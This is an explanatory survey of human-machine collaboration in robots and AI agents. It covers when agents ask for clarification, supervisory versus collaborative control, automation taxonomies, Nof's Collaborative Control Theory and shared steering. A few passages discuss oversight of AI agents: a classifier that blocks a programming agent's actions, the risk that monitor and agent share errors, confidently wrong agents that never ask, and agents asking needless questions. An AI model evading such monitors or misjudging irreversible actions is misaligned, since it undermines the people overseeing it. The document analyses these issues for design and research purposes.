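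In a blending task, an agent can badly misjudge its profit and still have no reason to ask. If it doesn't know today's price of glucose syrup, it expects a profit of $3,250 when the best possible is $2,800. But the best blend is the same at the price it assumes and at today's price, so the regret is zero. The agent should ask about the price of maltose, because that price does change the blend.

Tang and colleagues tested four models on tasks in which many of the important facts were paired with another that sounded just as important but didn't change the best plan. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly better than agents that asked indiscriminately. Their first plans were unworkable in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start, so most of the failures came from not finding out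 what they needed to know.

The test was harder than ordinary work in that the operator answered only questions about a specific object. Asking "any other constraints?" revealed nothing, although a real dispatcher would probably mention at least some of them. However, when 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions, their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Studies in which one language model questions another may therefore overstate how well the agents perform.

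Agents can also communicate without waiting for their turn. *Collaborative Gym* (2024) recruited people who needed help with travel plans, data analysis or literature surveys, and had them work with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one comparison, each person first took turns with the agent, then did a matched task in which either could act at any time. Participants rated the result and their own satisfaction. Because everyone took turns first, practice with the agent could make the second arrangement look better than it is.

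#### What happens in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to present a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify vague requests, 12% to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11% to seek approval.

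Anthropic takes the increase in questions on more complex tasks as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The data can't settle this because they include the number of questions but not whether each was worth asking. An agent that asked at random steps would also ask more questions on longer tasks. Another reason for caution is that Claude itself sorted the sessions by complexity and inferred why each stop occurred.

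When users interrupted the agent, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In some of these cases, the agent presumably should have asked.

### The machine that sees no reason to ask

The main objection to all these methods, as to Fong's robot, is that a machine that is confidently wrong doesn't ask. In the earlier illustration, suppose the true probability of a solid obstacle is still 0.3 but the robot estimates it at 0.02. By that estimate, driving on has an average cost of 2, and even a perfect answer would save only 1.6, which is less than the cost of 5 for asking. The robot therefore drives on, at a true average cost of 30. A crude robot that always took the detour would have had a cost of 20.

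Conformal prediction partly answers this objection by correcting the model's confidence against cases where people know the answer. But it guarantees a success rate only across all scenarios, and the permitted failures can include the cases the objection is about. If the model puts nearly all its confidence on one wrong plan, the prediction set contains only that plan and the robot acts without asking. A robot could meet its 85% target and still fail every time it encounters some unusual kind of object, if such objects are rare. Calibration also doesn't help when the robot's vision system labels rock as grass, because the method assumes the scene description is correct.

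Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably calibrated when guessing animals and less so when diagnosing diseases, yet the value-of-information agent did well overall. This suggests that moderate errors in the probabilities are tolerable, at least where questions impose little burden. The results are less reassuring for medicine, where errors matter most and the models' probabilities were worse.

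Another approach is to let a separate program decide. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, uses a classifier to review its agent's proposed actions. When the classifier blocks one, it sends an explanation back to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue. According to the company, this mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats, whereas some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The first figure counts chats and the second counts actions, so they don't give the size of the improvement. A low interruption rate is also good only if the classifier catches the dangerous actions. That depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the agent, which is doubtful if both use similar models.

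Fixed rules avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on the machine's confidence. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry lists permission requirements for running commands and editing files, in addition to the questions the agent chooses to ask. But people tire of giving permission. Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they hadn't stopped watching, but an interruption works only if the person notices the mistake in time.

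A sensible compromise is to keep the fixed rule for actions that nobody can undo and let the agent use its own estimate for the rest. The fixed rule might then rarely interrupt people, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take for outside customers are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The agents in Tang and colleagues' tests usually recovered after a rejected plan, and an agent can often recover after editing a file, but a robot can't recover after driving into a rock. The difficulty is deciding which actions are irreversible. Anthropic's 0.8% relies on Claude's judgement, and an agent can wrongly believe it can undo an action, just as a robot can wrongly believe it is looking at grass.

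## How does collaborative control differ from supervisory control?

Suppose an operator sends a robot across a field, and it stops at a patch of tall grass. Under supervisory control, the operator may be busy with other work. When he notices that the robot has stopped, he looks at the camera image, sees that it is only grass and sends a new command. Under collaborative control, the robot asks him whether it can drive through, and he says yes.

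Both robots needed the same brief look from a human, but the supervised robot's operator had to discover this himself and then work out what to do. The table compares the two arrangements on this task, largely as Fong and colleagues describe them.

| | Supervisory control | Collaborative control |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start an exchange? | Mainly the operator, by giving or changing a command | Either the operator or the robot |
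| Which loops does the human close? | The command loop | The command, perception and cognition loops |
| When is the division of work fixed? | Before the task, or when the operator decides to step in | During the task, through questions and answers |
| What happens if the human is silent? | The robot carries on with its last command or stays stopped | The robot may try to solve the problem itself, though some safeguards keep it halted |
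| Who must notice that the robot is out of its depth? | The operator | The robot, with the operator as a backup |

An operator closes the command loop by telling the robot to go around the grass, a perception loop by telling it that the obstacle is grass, and a cognition loop by judging how dangerous the scene is.

### Where the contrast blurs

This comparison comes from the designers of one of the two systems, and Sheridan's own account of supervisory control is less one-sided. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, he describes a supervisor who sends the robot's computer suggestions and assumptions as well as orders. The computer reports what the robot has accomplished, along with its difficulties and concerns, so the operator need not discover every problem alone. Fong and colleagues also acknowledge that a supervisor may take a turn at the controls, or control some variables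 while the robot controls the rest. Supervisory control can therefore include both traded and shared control.

The collaborative robot is less of a peer than the name suggests. Fong presents his model as an alternative to having the human always "in charge", but the operator still sets the strategy. Fong and colleagues compare the robot to a field technician who wears a camera so that an expert in an office can see what he sees and advise him. The comparison fits the question about the grass, but in Fong's system the operator also has authority over the robot.

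*Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) proposes a common framework for shared, traded and supervisory control, along with several related ideas about people and machines acting jointly.

In practice, when a supervised robot reports a difficulty, the supervisor has to decide what it should do next, whereas a human can answer a question from Fong's robot with a fact and let the robot decide what to do. A person can recognise grass at a glance, while planning a route across a field takes longer and requires some knowledge of the vehicle. But a designer could add such questions to almost any supervisory system, so collaborative control looks more like an extension of supervisory control than an alternative to it.

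### Dividing three roles separately

A designer who mixes supervisory and collaborative control needs a way to describe the mixture. Cummings and Bruni's human-automation collaboration taxonomy (HACT) provides one for planning decisions, such as where to send aircraft when bad weather closes an airport. It separates three roles. The moderator keeps the decision process going, for example by starting it or prompting someone for a choice. The generator produces possible solutions, and the decider selects one and can veto it. A human, a computer or both together can fill each role.

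The moderator, generator and decider roles each get a score from 2 to −2. A score of 2 means the human fills the role alone, −2 means the computer does, and 0 means they share it equally. The three scores together describe the system. Cummings and Bruni give the example of a route planner that scores (2, 1, 2). The operator runs the process, chooses every point on the route and makes the final decision, while the computer checks the fuel and warns of restricted zones.

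The Patriot missile system scores (−2, −2, 1). It detects a target, works out a response, and gives the operator about 15 seconds to veto it before firing. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the three scores show more clearly how little the operator contributes. He has most of the authority over the final decision but no part in producing the solution, and he has little time to form his own view. Patriot crews have killed three NATO airmen because they couldn't tell within those seconds that the targets were friendly aircraft.

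The Patriot also shows that letting a machine start an exchange doesn't make the arrangement collaborative in any useful sense. The Patriot presents a finished answer, while Fong's robot asks for help in reaching one. In HACT, they differ most in the generator role. When Fong's robot asks about the grass, it might score about (−1, 0, 1), meaning that the robot does most of the moderating, both partners contribute to the solution, and the human usually has the final say. The ten levels had no clear place for this question, so HACT improves on them here.

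#### A test with missile planners

In an experiment by Cummings and Bruni, 20 US Navy personnel matched Tomahawk missiles to missions. The human was the moderator and the decider in all three interfaces, with a score of 2 for both roles, and only the generator score varied. The first interface scored 1 because it showed tables of data and left nearly all the matching to the operator. The second scored 0 because the operator could also choose and rank search criteria and have the computer propose matches. The third scored −1 because it offered fewer criteria and relied more on the computer.

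Operators performed significantly worse with the third interface than with either of the others (p ≤ 0.031), while their performance with the first two did not differ significantly (p = 0.119). Cummings and Bruni conclude that people struggled when the computer led the search for solutions.

The result is suggestive, but the third interface also replaced the tables with graphics, which may have caused some of the trouble. The second interface let operators do the whole task by hand, as the first did. If many of them did so, that could explain why the two interfaces produced similar results.

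Cummings and Bruni acknowledge that the taxonomy describes a system but does not predict how well it will work. It also leaves out whether the roles change during a task, which matters for Fong's robot because its decider score would drop as soon as the operator failed to answer.

### Collaborators and supervisors in the same game

Azhar and Sklar (2016), in *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making*, compared collaborative and supervisory control directly by having the same people do the same task under both. Nearly all of the 60 participants were undergraduates. 27 worked with physical robots and 33 with simulated ones.

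Each person played a treasure hunt with a robot that searched rooms the player couldn't see. The team won points for identifying objects correctly and lost points for mistakes. The robot used energy whenever it moved, gathered sensor data or sent the data back, so it couldn't search everywhere. The team had to decide which rooms to visit and in what order, and whether the pictures from each room showed any treasure.

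Everyone played with two robots, "Mary" and "Fiona", and half the players started with each. Mary followed the player's orders. The player chose the rooms and their order from a map, and Mary worked out the shortest path between rooms. Fiona made her own plan while the player made another, and the two had to agree on one before she moved. They also had to agree on what the pictures showed.

#### How the robot argued

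Fiona used computational argumentation, a method in which a program supports each claim with facts and rules and checks whether any of its information counts against the claim. She kept separate records of her own beliefs and of what she believed the player believed. If the two conflicted, she started a persuasion dialogue. If only one partner seemed to know something, the other could ask about it in an information-seeking dialogue. If neither knew, they could look for the answer together in an inquiry. Players replied by choosing from a list, so Fiona didn't have to process ordinary language.

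In one game the player wanted to visit rooms 3, 4, 6 and 5 in that order, while the robot, Fiona, preferred 4, 5, 6 and 3. Fiona pointed out the conflict and let him agree, disagree or ask why. He asked why, Fiona replied that its route had a lower cost, and he accepted it. If he had disagreed, the robot would have followed his plan. Azhar and Sklar let the human make the final decision partly because the law holds a person responsible for what a robot does.

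#### What the experiment found

Players took longer to decide with Fiona, but then carried out the plan faster, covered less distance and scored more points. All four differences were statistically significant at the 1% level. The F values in the table compare the variation between the two robots with the variation among games played with the same kind of robot. Azhar and Sklar report no effect sizes, so the last column gives partial eta squared, calculated here from their F values as F ÷ (F + 116). This is roughly the share of variation associated with the choice of robot, after excluding variation due to other factors.

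| Measure | Better result with | F | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent deciding | Mary | 55.33 | 0.32 |
| Time spent carrying out the plan | Fiona | 24.25 | 0.17 |
| Distance travelled | Fiona | 27.32 | 0.19 |
| Game score | Fiona | 15.02 | 0.11 |

Most of these effects are large by the usual rules of thumb. The researchers tested the two times separately, so the figures don't show whether the whole job took less time with Fiona.

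Players also trusted Fiona more, found her easier to collaborate with and felt they understood the task better. Azhar and Sklar had expected her to demand more effort, since a partner who offers opinions can be harder to work with than one who only obeys, but players reported no significant difference in mental demand or communication effort.

#### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment's main weakness is that Fiona had a route planner and shared its results, while players with Mary had to judge the order of the rooms by eye, without distance estimates. A supervisor with the same planner on the screen might have found equally short routes without any argument. The experiment therefore shows that people do better with a planner that talks to them than with no help in choosing the order, but not how much the talking contributed.

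Mary is also a poor example of supervisory control. Azhar and Sklar place her decision-making at level 1 of the ten levels, where the human makes every decision, and Fiona's at levels 2 to 5. Sheridan's supervisor could have a computer that offers alternatives, so Sheridan's system might resemble Fiona more than Mary.

No one tested Fiona without a human either. *Can AI Make the Team*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that researchers at the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence found that human-AI combinations performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The treasure hunt may be an exception, because the robot was better at planning routes and the humans were presumably better at recognising objects. Testing the robot alone would have settled whether it was an exception.

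The analysis also has statistical problems. It seems to treat each person's two games as if they were played by different people. This probably understates the difference between the robots, because it doesn't compare each player's two games with each other, and it makes the effect sizes rough. The trust result is more doubtful because the analysis appears to count several answers from the same person as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Azhar and Sklar also misread their check for normally distributed data, taking low p-values as a sign of normality when they are evidence against it. With 60 games for each robot, this mistake may not matter much.

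Few laboratories are set up to improve on the experiment. Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025) describes a review of about 100 testbeds for human-agent teams. Humans led in most of them, and only two allowed either the human or the agent to lead. Leading a team involves more than asking a question, but a testbed with a fixed leader is unlikely to reveal much about how partners take turns initiating.

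### How many robots can one person serve?

Fiona's players had one robot and nothing else to do. Researchers estimate how many robots one person could look after with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore it. If a robot can work alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can serve four others like it during those 8 minutes, for a total of five robots.

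Questions can change both times. The figures below are invented, but they show how sensitive the result is.

| Arrangement | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator finds the problem and gives new commands | 8 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 |
| The robot asks a yes-or-no question instead | 8 minutes | 20 seconds | 25 |
| The robot asks, but needs help more often | 2 minutes | 20 seconds | 7 |
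| As above, but the operator needs 20 seconds to recall what the robot was doing | 2 minutes | 40 seconds | 4 |

A good question shortens the interaction because the robot has already identified the problem and chosen the picture. Fong and colleagues stress that it also saves the operator from watching every robot to find out which one is stuck. But asking too often can cancel the whole advantage. In the last row, the operator serves fewer robots than he could without questions, even though each exchange takes a third of the time.

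The formula also assumes that the robots never need help at the same time. Suppose the operator has seven robots, as in the third row, and both the time between questions and the time to answer vary randomly, following exponential distributions (a common assumption in queueing theory). Each question then waits about 32 seconds on average before the operator gets to it, which is longer than he takes to answer. The robots stand still for about 30% of the time, compared with 14% if their questions never overlapped. With four robots, the average wait drops to about 11 seconds.

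Fong's robots can avoid some of this waiting by acting without an answer, but that raises fan-out only if their own solutions are good enough.

Sheridan also expected one command station to supervise many robots, so serving several isn't unique to collaborative control. Fong and colleagues' outdoor test used only two robots, well below any limit in the table. Testing whether questions increase fan-out would require adding robots, with and without the questions, until performance dropped.

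### The dispute over levels of automation

Fan-out is higher for robots that people can leave alone, and the ten levels of automation also grade machines by how much they do without people. Critics think this emphasis on independence is a poor guide to designing joint work. *Coactive Design* (2010) argues that future teams of humans and machines will need machines that are better at interdependent work, as well as more autonomous ones. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues develop this argument into an approach to designing support for interdependence.

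Interdependence includes both help that a partner needs and help that only makes the work go better. The robot may be unable to cross the field unless someone identifies the grass, while a warning about mud further on would only save it time. A coactive designer looks for both kinds of help in each part of a task, then asks whether the partners can observe each other's state, predict what the other will do, and direct each other when necessary.

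These requirements explain two complaints from the volunteers who drove Fong's robot. Neelix couldn't predict its path, and Spock couldn't direct it while it waited for an answer. Moving the robot up or down a level wouldn't have fixed either problem.

In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that more intelligent machines need more collaborative skill. A more capable robot should need less help, but people will probably give it harder jobs and watch it less closely. As a result, when it does need help, the person may know little about what it has been doing.

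#### The defence of levels

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) summarises the dispute over scales of automation levels. Critics, including Bradshaw and colleagues, say that the scales lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of work, and treat humans and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley disagree. They say that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers measure how automation affects workload, performance and situation awareness. They add that a system can change level during a task, and that designers have to decide how much to automate anyway.

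The committee goes too far in considering the critics' claims refuted. Kaber and Endsley have a good answer to the charge that levels of automation are useless, because research based on them has produced findings that designers can apply. One is the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance while everything works but can worsen it when the automation fails, because people have come to depend on it. Intermediate levels keep people better informed than full automation does, but usually not well enough to prevent the problem.

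However, the lumberjack effect also supports the critics' argument that humans and machines aren't interchangeable. The research shows that people are less ready to take over a function once a machine performs it, so handing it over also changes the work that remains. A designer can't tell from the level of automation what the human will then need to know.

The National Academies committee seems to accept this in its recommendations. It calls for research on how humans and AI can collaborate on shared functions, points to a lack of methods for analysing their interactions in detail, and names Johnson's work as a promising start. A sensible designer could use both approaches, choosing a rough level for each function and then checking what the partners need from each other at that level. Neither side has shown in a controlled comparison that its method leads to better systems.

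#### Grading AI agents by the user's role

The same dispute now extends to AI agents. Tsamados (2024) considers systems built on foundation models, which are trained on vast datasets and can respond differently to the same input. Using examples from defence, the article argues that human control of such systems is better understood as something people and machines produce together than as supervision by humans alone. The argument has some force, since a supervisor can't easily set limits in advance for a system whose behaviour he can't predict. But a person working alongside such a system also has to cope with its unpredictability.

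Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, keep the idea of a scale but define each level by what the user does. The five user roles, from least to most agent autonomy, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and uses the agent when needed. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant advises while the agent leads, an approver is needed mainly for important decisions or when the agent is stuck, and an observer watches. The researchers treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so a developer could give a very capable agent little autonomy.

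On this scale, the human acts as a consultant when the robot asks about the grass, even though Fong called the arrangement collaborative. But he is an operator when he marks the robot's destination on a map, and an approver when the robot asks whether to disable its collision safeguards. He may play all three roles within a few minutes, so assigning the whole system a single level would hide most of what a designer needs to know.

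## How does Collaborative Control Theory design large networks of people and machines?

Nof designed Collaborative Control Theory (CCT) for e-Work in large networks, such as a manufacturer with several factories, dozens of suppliers and its own scheduling software. An operator can step in when one robot needs help, but no single person can settle every problem in a network this large. People and programs wait for each other's results, place conflicting orders and sometimes drop out without warning.

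Nof's 2003 review gives several reasons for his premise that e-Work fails without well-designed support. Computers make each order or design change cheaper, but people may then make many more of them to correct errors and meet special requests, so the total cost can rise. Outsourcing a task to a specialist may save money on the task but adds coordination costs. Software can also replace the intermediaries who passed information along, leaving the remaining staff to do more of the coordinating.

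The premise is plausible but hard to test, because people can blame almost any failed project on poor support for collaboration. The individual principles are more specific.

### From three principles to eight

The 2003 review described three principles: planning cooperation in advance, letting people and software work in parallel, and automating how conflicts are handled. Nof (2006), in *Robotics, Agents, and e-Work*, presented three more, on tolerating faults, joining or leaving an alliance, and finding new lines of communication in an emergency. Zhong, Reyes Levalle and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, list a seventh, borrowing methods from nature. For instance, ants coordinate by leaving simple scent trails, and software agents can share small traces of information instead of every detail.

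A later list of eight principles omits the one about nature, adds best matching, and separates out "Keep It Simple, System", which Nof had treated as part of parallelism. Under this last principle, software may be as complex as necessary if it runs by itself, follows people's instructions and is simple for them to use. New versions shouldn't force staff to retrain repeatedly.

Nof represents all these systems as networks, written N = {V, E}. V is the set of nodes, which may be people, robots, sensors or companies, and E is the set of channels between them. Work can also happen in a channel, as when a company tests goods for quality during shipping.

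### Planning who does what

Collaboration requirement planning has two phases. Before the work starts, planners match the requirements to the available resources and decide who does what, how and when. During the work, people or software revise the plan as conditions change. In Nof's notation:

Before the work: R₀ + N₀ → N₁

During the work: R(t) + N₀ → N₂(t)

Here R₀ is the initial set of requirements, N₀ is the initial network, and N₁ is the planned network. R(t) and N₂(t) are the requirements and the network at time t. The arrows only summarise the process, so a designer still needs a method for finding a good plan.

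In *Dynamic lines of collaboration in e-Work systems*, Zhong presents a planning protocol for robotic harvesting. Different vegetables need different grips, so the robots use grippers that people can reconfigure. The protocol chooses the configurations, aiming for the best quality and yield across several vegetables.

### Letting people and software work in parallel

According to the parallelism principle, a task should wait for another task only if it depends on that task. Software can prepare information while the person who needs it is busy or asleep. In Nof's factory example, several assembly stations share a tester. If a worker keeps the tester while repairing a fault, the other stations have to wait. Given data on how long repairs take and how often they succeed, a scheduling program can assign the tester to another station during the repair.

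Dividing a job into parallel work adds communication, transport and equipment costs, so more parallelism isn't always better. Nof looks for the optimal degree of parallelism, where the gain in output balances these costs. His 2006 slides compare two companies planning their work separately with the same companies planning it together.

| Arrangement | Subtasks | Π | T | Total (Φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
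| Company A | 16 | 1.0350 | 0.3558 | 1.3908 |
| Company B | 36 | 0.3889 | 0.2049 | 0.5938 |
| A and B, planned separately | 52 | 1.4239 | 0.5607 | 1.9846 |
| A and B, planned together | 26 | 1.1666 | 0.6404 | 1.8071 |

The slides don't define the symbols, but Φ is always the sum of Π and T. Π probably measures the work itself and T the communication. If so, planning together reduced the work by 18% but increased communication by 14%, which reduced the total by 9%.

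### Detecting and settling conflicts

As a network gains collaborators, they have more exchanges, which produce more errors and conflicts. Designers who follow CCT place detection programs throughout the network to catch a problem before it causes others. They also try to settle conflicts with little effort. Nof describes a program for people who disagree about a factory's layout. It first supports direct negotiation. If that fails, it moves on to mediation by a third party, then to involving additional parties, then to persuasion, and finally to a formal ruling.

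Nof's case for leaving most of this to software is based on an analysis by Huang and Nof, in which the cost depends on q, the share of human involvement, and on s. The 2003 review defines s as the probability of settling a conflict in one round of negotiation, but the 2006 slides define it as the rate of conflicts. A high s would therefore be desirable under the review's definition but not under the slides'.

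The slides plot the cost over 15 rounds for nine values of s. The cost rises exponentially when q is 0.2 and levels off when q is 0. The plots compare a fair amount of human involvement with none, so they don't show whether the cost would stay manageable with a little human help.

They also leave out the possibility that people are better than software at settling some conflicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program settles a conflict in 10% of rounds and that each round costs 1. The program needs 10 rounds on average, for a total cost of 10. A person who costs 5 per round but succeeds in 80% of rounds needs 1.25 rounds on average, for a total cost of 6.25. The program becomes cheaper only if its success rate per round is above 16%.

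Nof's slides do include a system that keeps people involved. NEFUSER, an error-recovery system for robotic assembly, can request help as Fong's robot does, but its requests also include a suggested action.

### Building a reliable team from unreliable members

Another principle is that a team of weak agents, such as cheap sensors, can achieve more than a single excellent agent could if the team has good rules for coping with faults. In Nof's 2007 illustration, a message normally travels through nodes 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9 of a sensor network. If a node or link fails, the network switches to a backup route, such as 1-2-3-6-9 or 1-4-7-8-9, depending on how much energy is available and how fast the message must arrive. The first backup works if node 5 has failed, but not if node 6 has.

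A team can also correct wrong readings by voting. In the following example, which is not Nof's, five sensors are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right if at least three sensors are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421

The five cheap sensors are therefore right 94.2% of the time, compared with 90% for a single better sensor. Three cheap sensors would be right 89.6% of the time.

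The advantage shrinks if the sensors tend to fail together. Suppose fog sometimes makes all the sensors give the same reading, which is still right 80% of the time, and they err independently when there is no fog.

| Share of readings with fog | Accuracy of five sensors | Upper limit with any number of sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.2% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 98% |
| 30% | 89.9% | 94% |
| 50% | 87.1% | 90% |
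| 100% | 80.0% | 80% |

When about 30% of readings have fog, the better sensor overtakes the team of five. At 50%, even an unlimited number of cheap sensors would only match it. In that case, a designer should spend the money on a different type of sensor that works in fog rather than on more of the same type.

Nof even claims that a weak team can outperform a faultless agent. This can't be true of accuracy, since no vote can be more accurate than a sensor that is never wrong. The claim makes more sense if "faultless" means that the agent never breaks down, or if the job requires sensors in several places at once.

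### Joining, rerouting and matching

Under the principle of association and dissociation, a company, robot or sensor should join a network if the expected gains exceed the costs, and should keep checking whether to stay. The same test applies to the network's decision about each member. For example, a supplier might gain 50 from joining an alliance at a cost of 35, but the alliance should refuse if the supplier would bring in only 15 and add 20 in coordination costs. Nof leaves open how contractual penalties should affect these decisions. A large enough penalty could keep a member in an alliance that no longer benefits it.

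Zhong and colleagues apply the principle in HUB-CI, an online platform where people in different places design products together and use remote robots to build prototypes. The platform assigns designers to projects to minimise the total cost of mismatches.

Dynamic lines of collaboration set who contacts whom and through which channel, and they change over time. They matter most in an emergency. When part of a water or power network fails, the failure can spread, so repair crews need to reach the right places in the right order. Zhong developed one protocol that uses the network's structure to decide where to station crews, and others that schedule repairs to minimise the total delay. The brain's ability to rewire itself inspired the scheduling protocols.

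Zhong reports significantly better performance than with conventional methods on both simulated networks and real water and power networks. The tests on real networks presumably used their layouts in software, since testing a repair schedule on a working power grid would require damaging it first.

Best matching means choosing pairs, such as suppliers and customers, for the benefit of the whole network. Moghaddam and Nof (2017), in *Best Matching Theory & Applications*, consider it essential to any distributed system, natural or artificial. In the simplest textbook version, where each supplier serves one customer, the task is to

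minimise Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the cost of having supplier i serve customer j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if they are a pair and 0 if they aren't. Suppose supplier A can serve customer 1 at a cost of 2 and customer 2 at a cost of 3, while supplier B's costs are 4 and 9. Choosing the cheapest pair first gives A customer 1 and leaves B with customer 2, for a total of 11. Swapping the customers reduces the total to 7.

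The formula finds the best match for the network, but if each side cares about its own costs, supplier A and customer 1 would both rather keep each other. Somebody then needs the authority to impose the better match, or has to compensate them for accepting it.

### What happened when researchers applied the theory

Zhong and colleagues tried to measure the benefits of CCT with an index of "collaborative intelligence", which they adapted from a theoretical measure of machine intelligence. For an agent or team ω, the index is

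CI(ω) = Σ 2^(−C(n)) × R(n, ω)

The sum covers each sub-network n in which the team works. C(n) is the sub-network's complexity, and R(n, ω) is the reward the team earns there. Each additional unit of complexity halves the weight of the reward.

#### A robotic repair

In one experiment, two operators in different places commanded a set of robots to carry out a complicated repair, with complexity measured by the number of commands they needed. The reward was 2^(−μ) + 2^(−σ), where μ is the average time to complete the task and σ is its standard deviation, so the team scored higher when it was fast and consistent. The team's collaborative intelligence was 21% higher with HUB-CI than without it.

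The 21% figure isn't the share of time the team saved, and it depends on how the researchers scaled the times before applying the formula. For example, a 20% drop in average time raises the part of the reward based on average time by 15% if the times are scaled as 1 and 0.8, but by 32% if they are scaled as 2 and 1.6. Zhong and colleagues report that the team finished sooner and more consistently with HUB-CI, but they don't give the times or the number of participants.

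#### A production line

The results for a production line are easier to interpret, although they come from a simulation. The researchers modelled a real line for packaged consumer goods, with random machine breakdowns. Under the CCT-based strategy, the machines predicted disruptions and prepared for them with spare capacity, parallel processing and stocks of parts between stations.

Compared with four established strategies, this strategy increased output by 0.45%, reduced unfinished goods on the line by 24% and made output 43% less variable. The output gain is small, only 45 packs an hour on a line that produces 10,000, so the main benefit would be steadier production with less unfinished stock. Zhong and colleagues call the results "solid proof" that such methods can make supply networks more resilient, which is too strong a claim for a simulation of one line. Because the collaborators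 were machines, the results also provide little evidence about collaboration with people.

#### A network of companies

Another simulation involved seven companies and 21 customers over three periods. In the first scenario, the companies didn't collaborate. In the second, companies with spare capacity took over orders from overloaded ones, and in the third, a protocol also matched companies to customers. The researchers report that this matching drastically improved costs and service, while companies used their resources about as well as under less careful collaboration.

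The researchers couldn't define the complexity of this network, so they dropped that half of the formula and compared only the rewards. They gave equal weight to cost, service, stability and resource use. A company that cares mostly about cost might reach a different ranking.

#### Robots in greenhouses

Nof's group has more recently applied the theory to greenhouses, where early signs of stress in a plant can reveal disease. In *A collaborative control protocol for agricultural robot routing with online adaptation*, Dusadeerungsikul and Nof (2019) combine people, a mobile robot and sensors. One algorithm plans the robot's route between plants, and another adapts the search as the robot works. They report that the protocol finds more of the infected plants and works more efficiently.

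*Agricultural cyber physical system collaboration for greenhouse stress management* (Guo, Dusadeerungsikul and Nof, 2018) used mathematical analysis and simulation to compare a system based on CCT with an alternative. The CCT system was better at detecting stress with human help, coping with conflicts and errors, and responding to emergencies. A simulation can show whether a route is efficient, but its results for human help depend on how realistically the researchers modelled the people.

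Work on CCT continued until at least 2024, when Dusadeerungsikul and Nof published *Cyber-Collaborative Algorithms and Protocols*, a book on optimising agricultural robots. No CCT work from 2025 or 2026 has come to light, though some may exist.

All of these studies come from Nof's group at Purdue or its collaborators, and they mostly compare a complete CCT system with an alternative. An independent team could learn more by removing one principle at a time from a working system, because a good routing algorithm might cause most of an improvement that the researchers credit to collaboration.

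### Human judgement, trust and authority

Nof is mainly concerned with how much people can handle. Parallel work and automatic conflict resolution are both meant to relieve them of excess information and tasks. He says less about when a person's judgement is better than a program's, which the greenhouse research addresses more directly. *Human-In-The-loop of Cyber Physical Agricultural Robotic Systems* argues that removing people entirely can make a system worse, because conditions in a greenhouse change in ways that designers can't fully specify or automate.

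As early as 2003, Nof asked whether workers and managers would trust software agents' results and accept computer-aided negotiations. In 2007 he wrote that performance measures should include trustworthiness, but none of that paper's eight open questions is about whether people trust the system. Trust matters because managers can make a matching protocol of little use by overriding its decisions, or cause harm by following a bad match without checking it.

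Nof asks planners to decide when an agent may act on its own and what central authorisation it needs, and he proposes measuring an agent's level of autonomy. But he gives no general rule for setting that level, or for deciding who is responsible when a network of people and programs makes a mistake.

The network model, N = {V, E}, makes it easy to overlook whether a backup node has the authority of the node it replaces. In Nof's example of an emergency, node 8 replaces node 6, changing the line 1-2-5-6-9 to 1-2-5-8-9. If node 6 is a radio relay, any other relay can take its place. But if node 6 is the engineer who has to approve shutting off a town's water, the new line may carry the order to the valve without including anyone entitled to give it. The model represents both cases the same way, so designers need to record separately which nodes have authority and whether a backup inherits it.

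## How can a human and a machine steer the same thing at once?

The people and machines in a supply network mostly work on different things. In a powered wheelchair or a remotely driven robot arm, a human and a computer may both send commands to the same motors many times a second, and the motors can follow only one command at a time. The usual way to combine the commands is linear blending, which takes a weighted average:

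command = (1 − α) × human's input + α × machine's input

The machine's weight, α, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a wheelchair user steers 30° left, the machine steers 10° left, and α is 0.25. The chair then turns 25° left.

In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) trace this kind of help to 1963, when an engineer proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise. They argue that many later designs are blends with different rules for α. For example, a field of virtual forces that pushes a robot away from obstacles is a blend with a constant α. In a virtual fixture, which guides the operator's hand along a set path, α determines how stiff the guidance is.

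### Guessing what the human wants

The machine needs some idea of the human's goal to contribute a useful command. Dragan and Srinivasa consider a person moving a robot arm towards one of several objects, where the robot has to infer which one.

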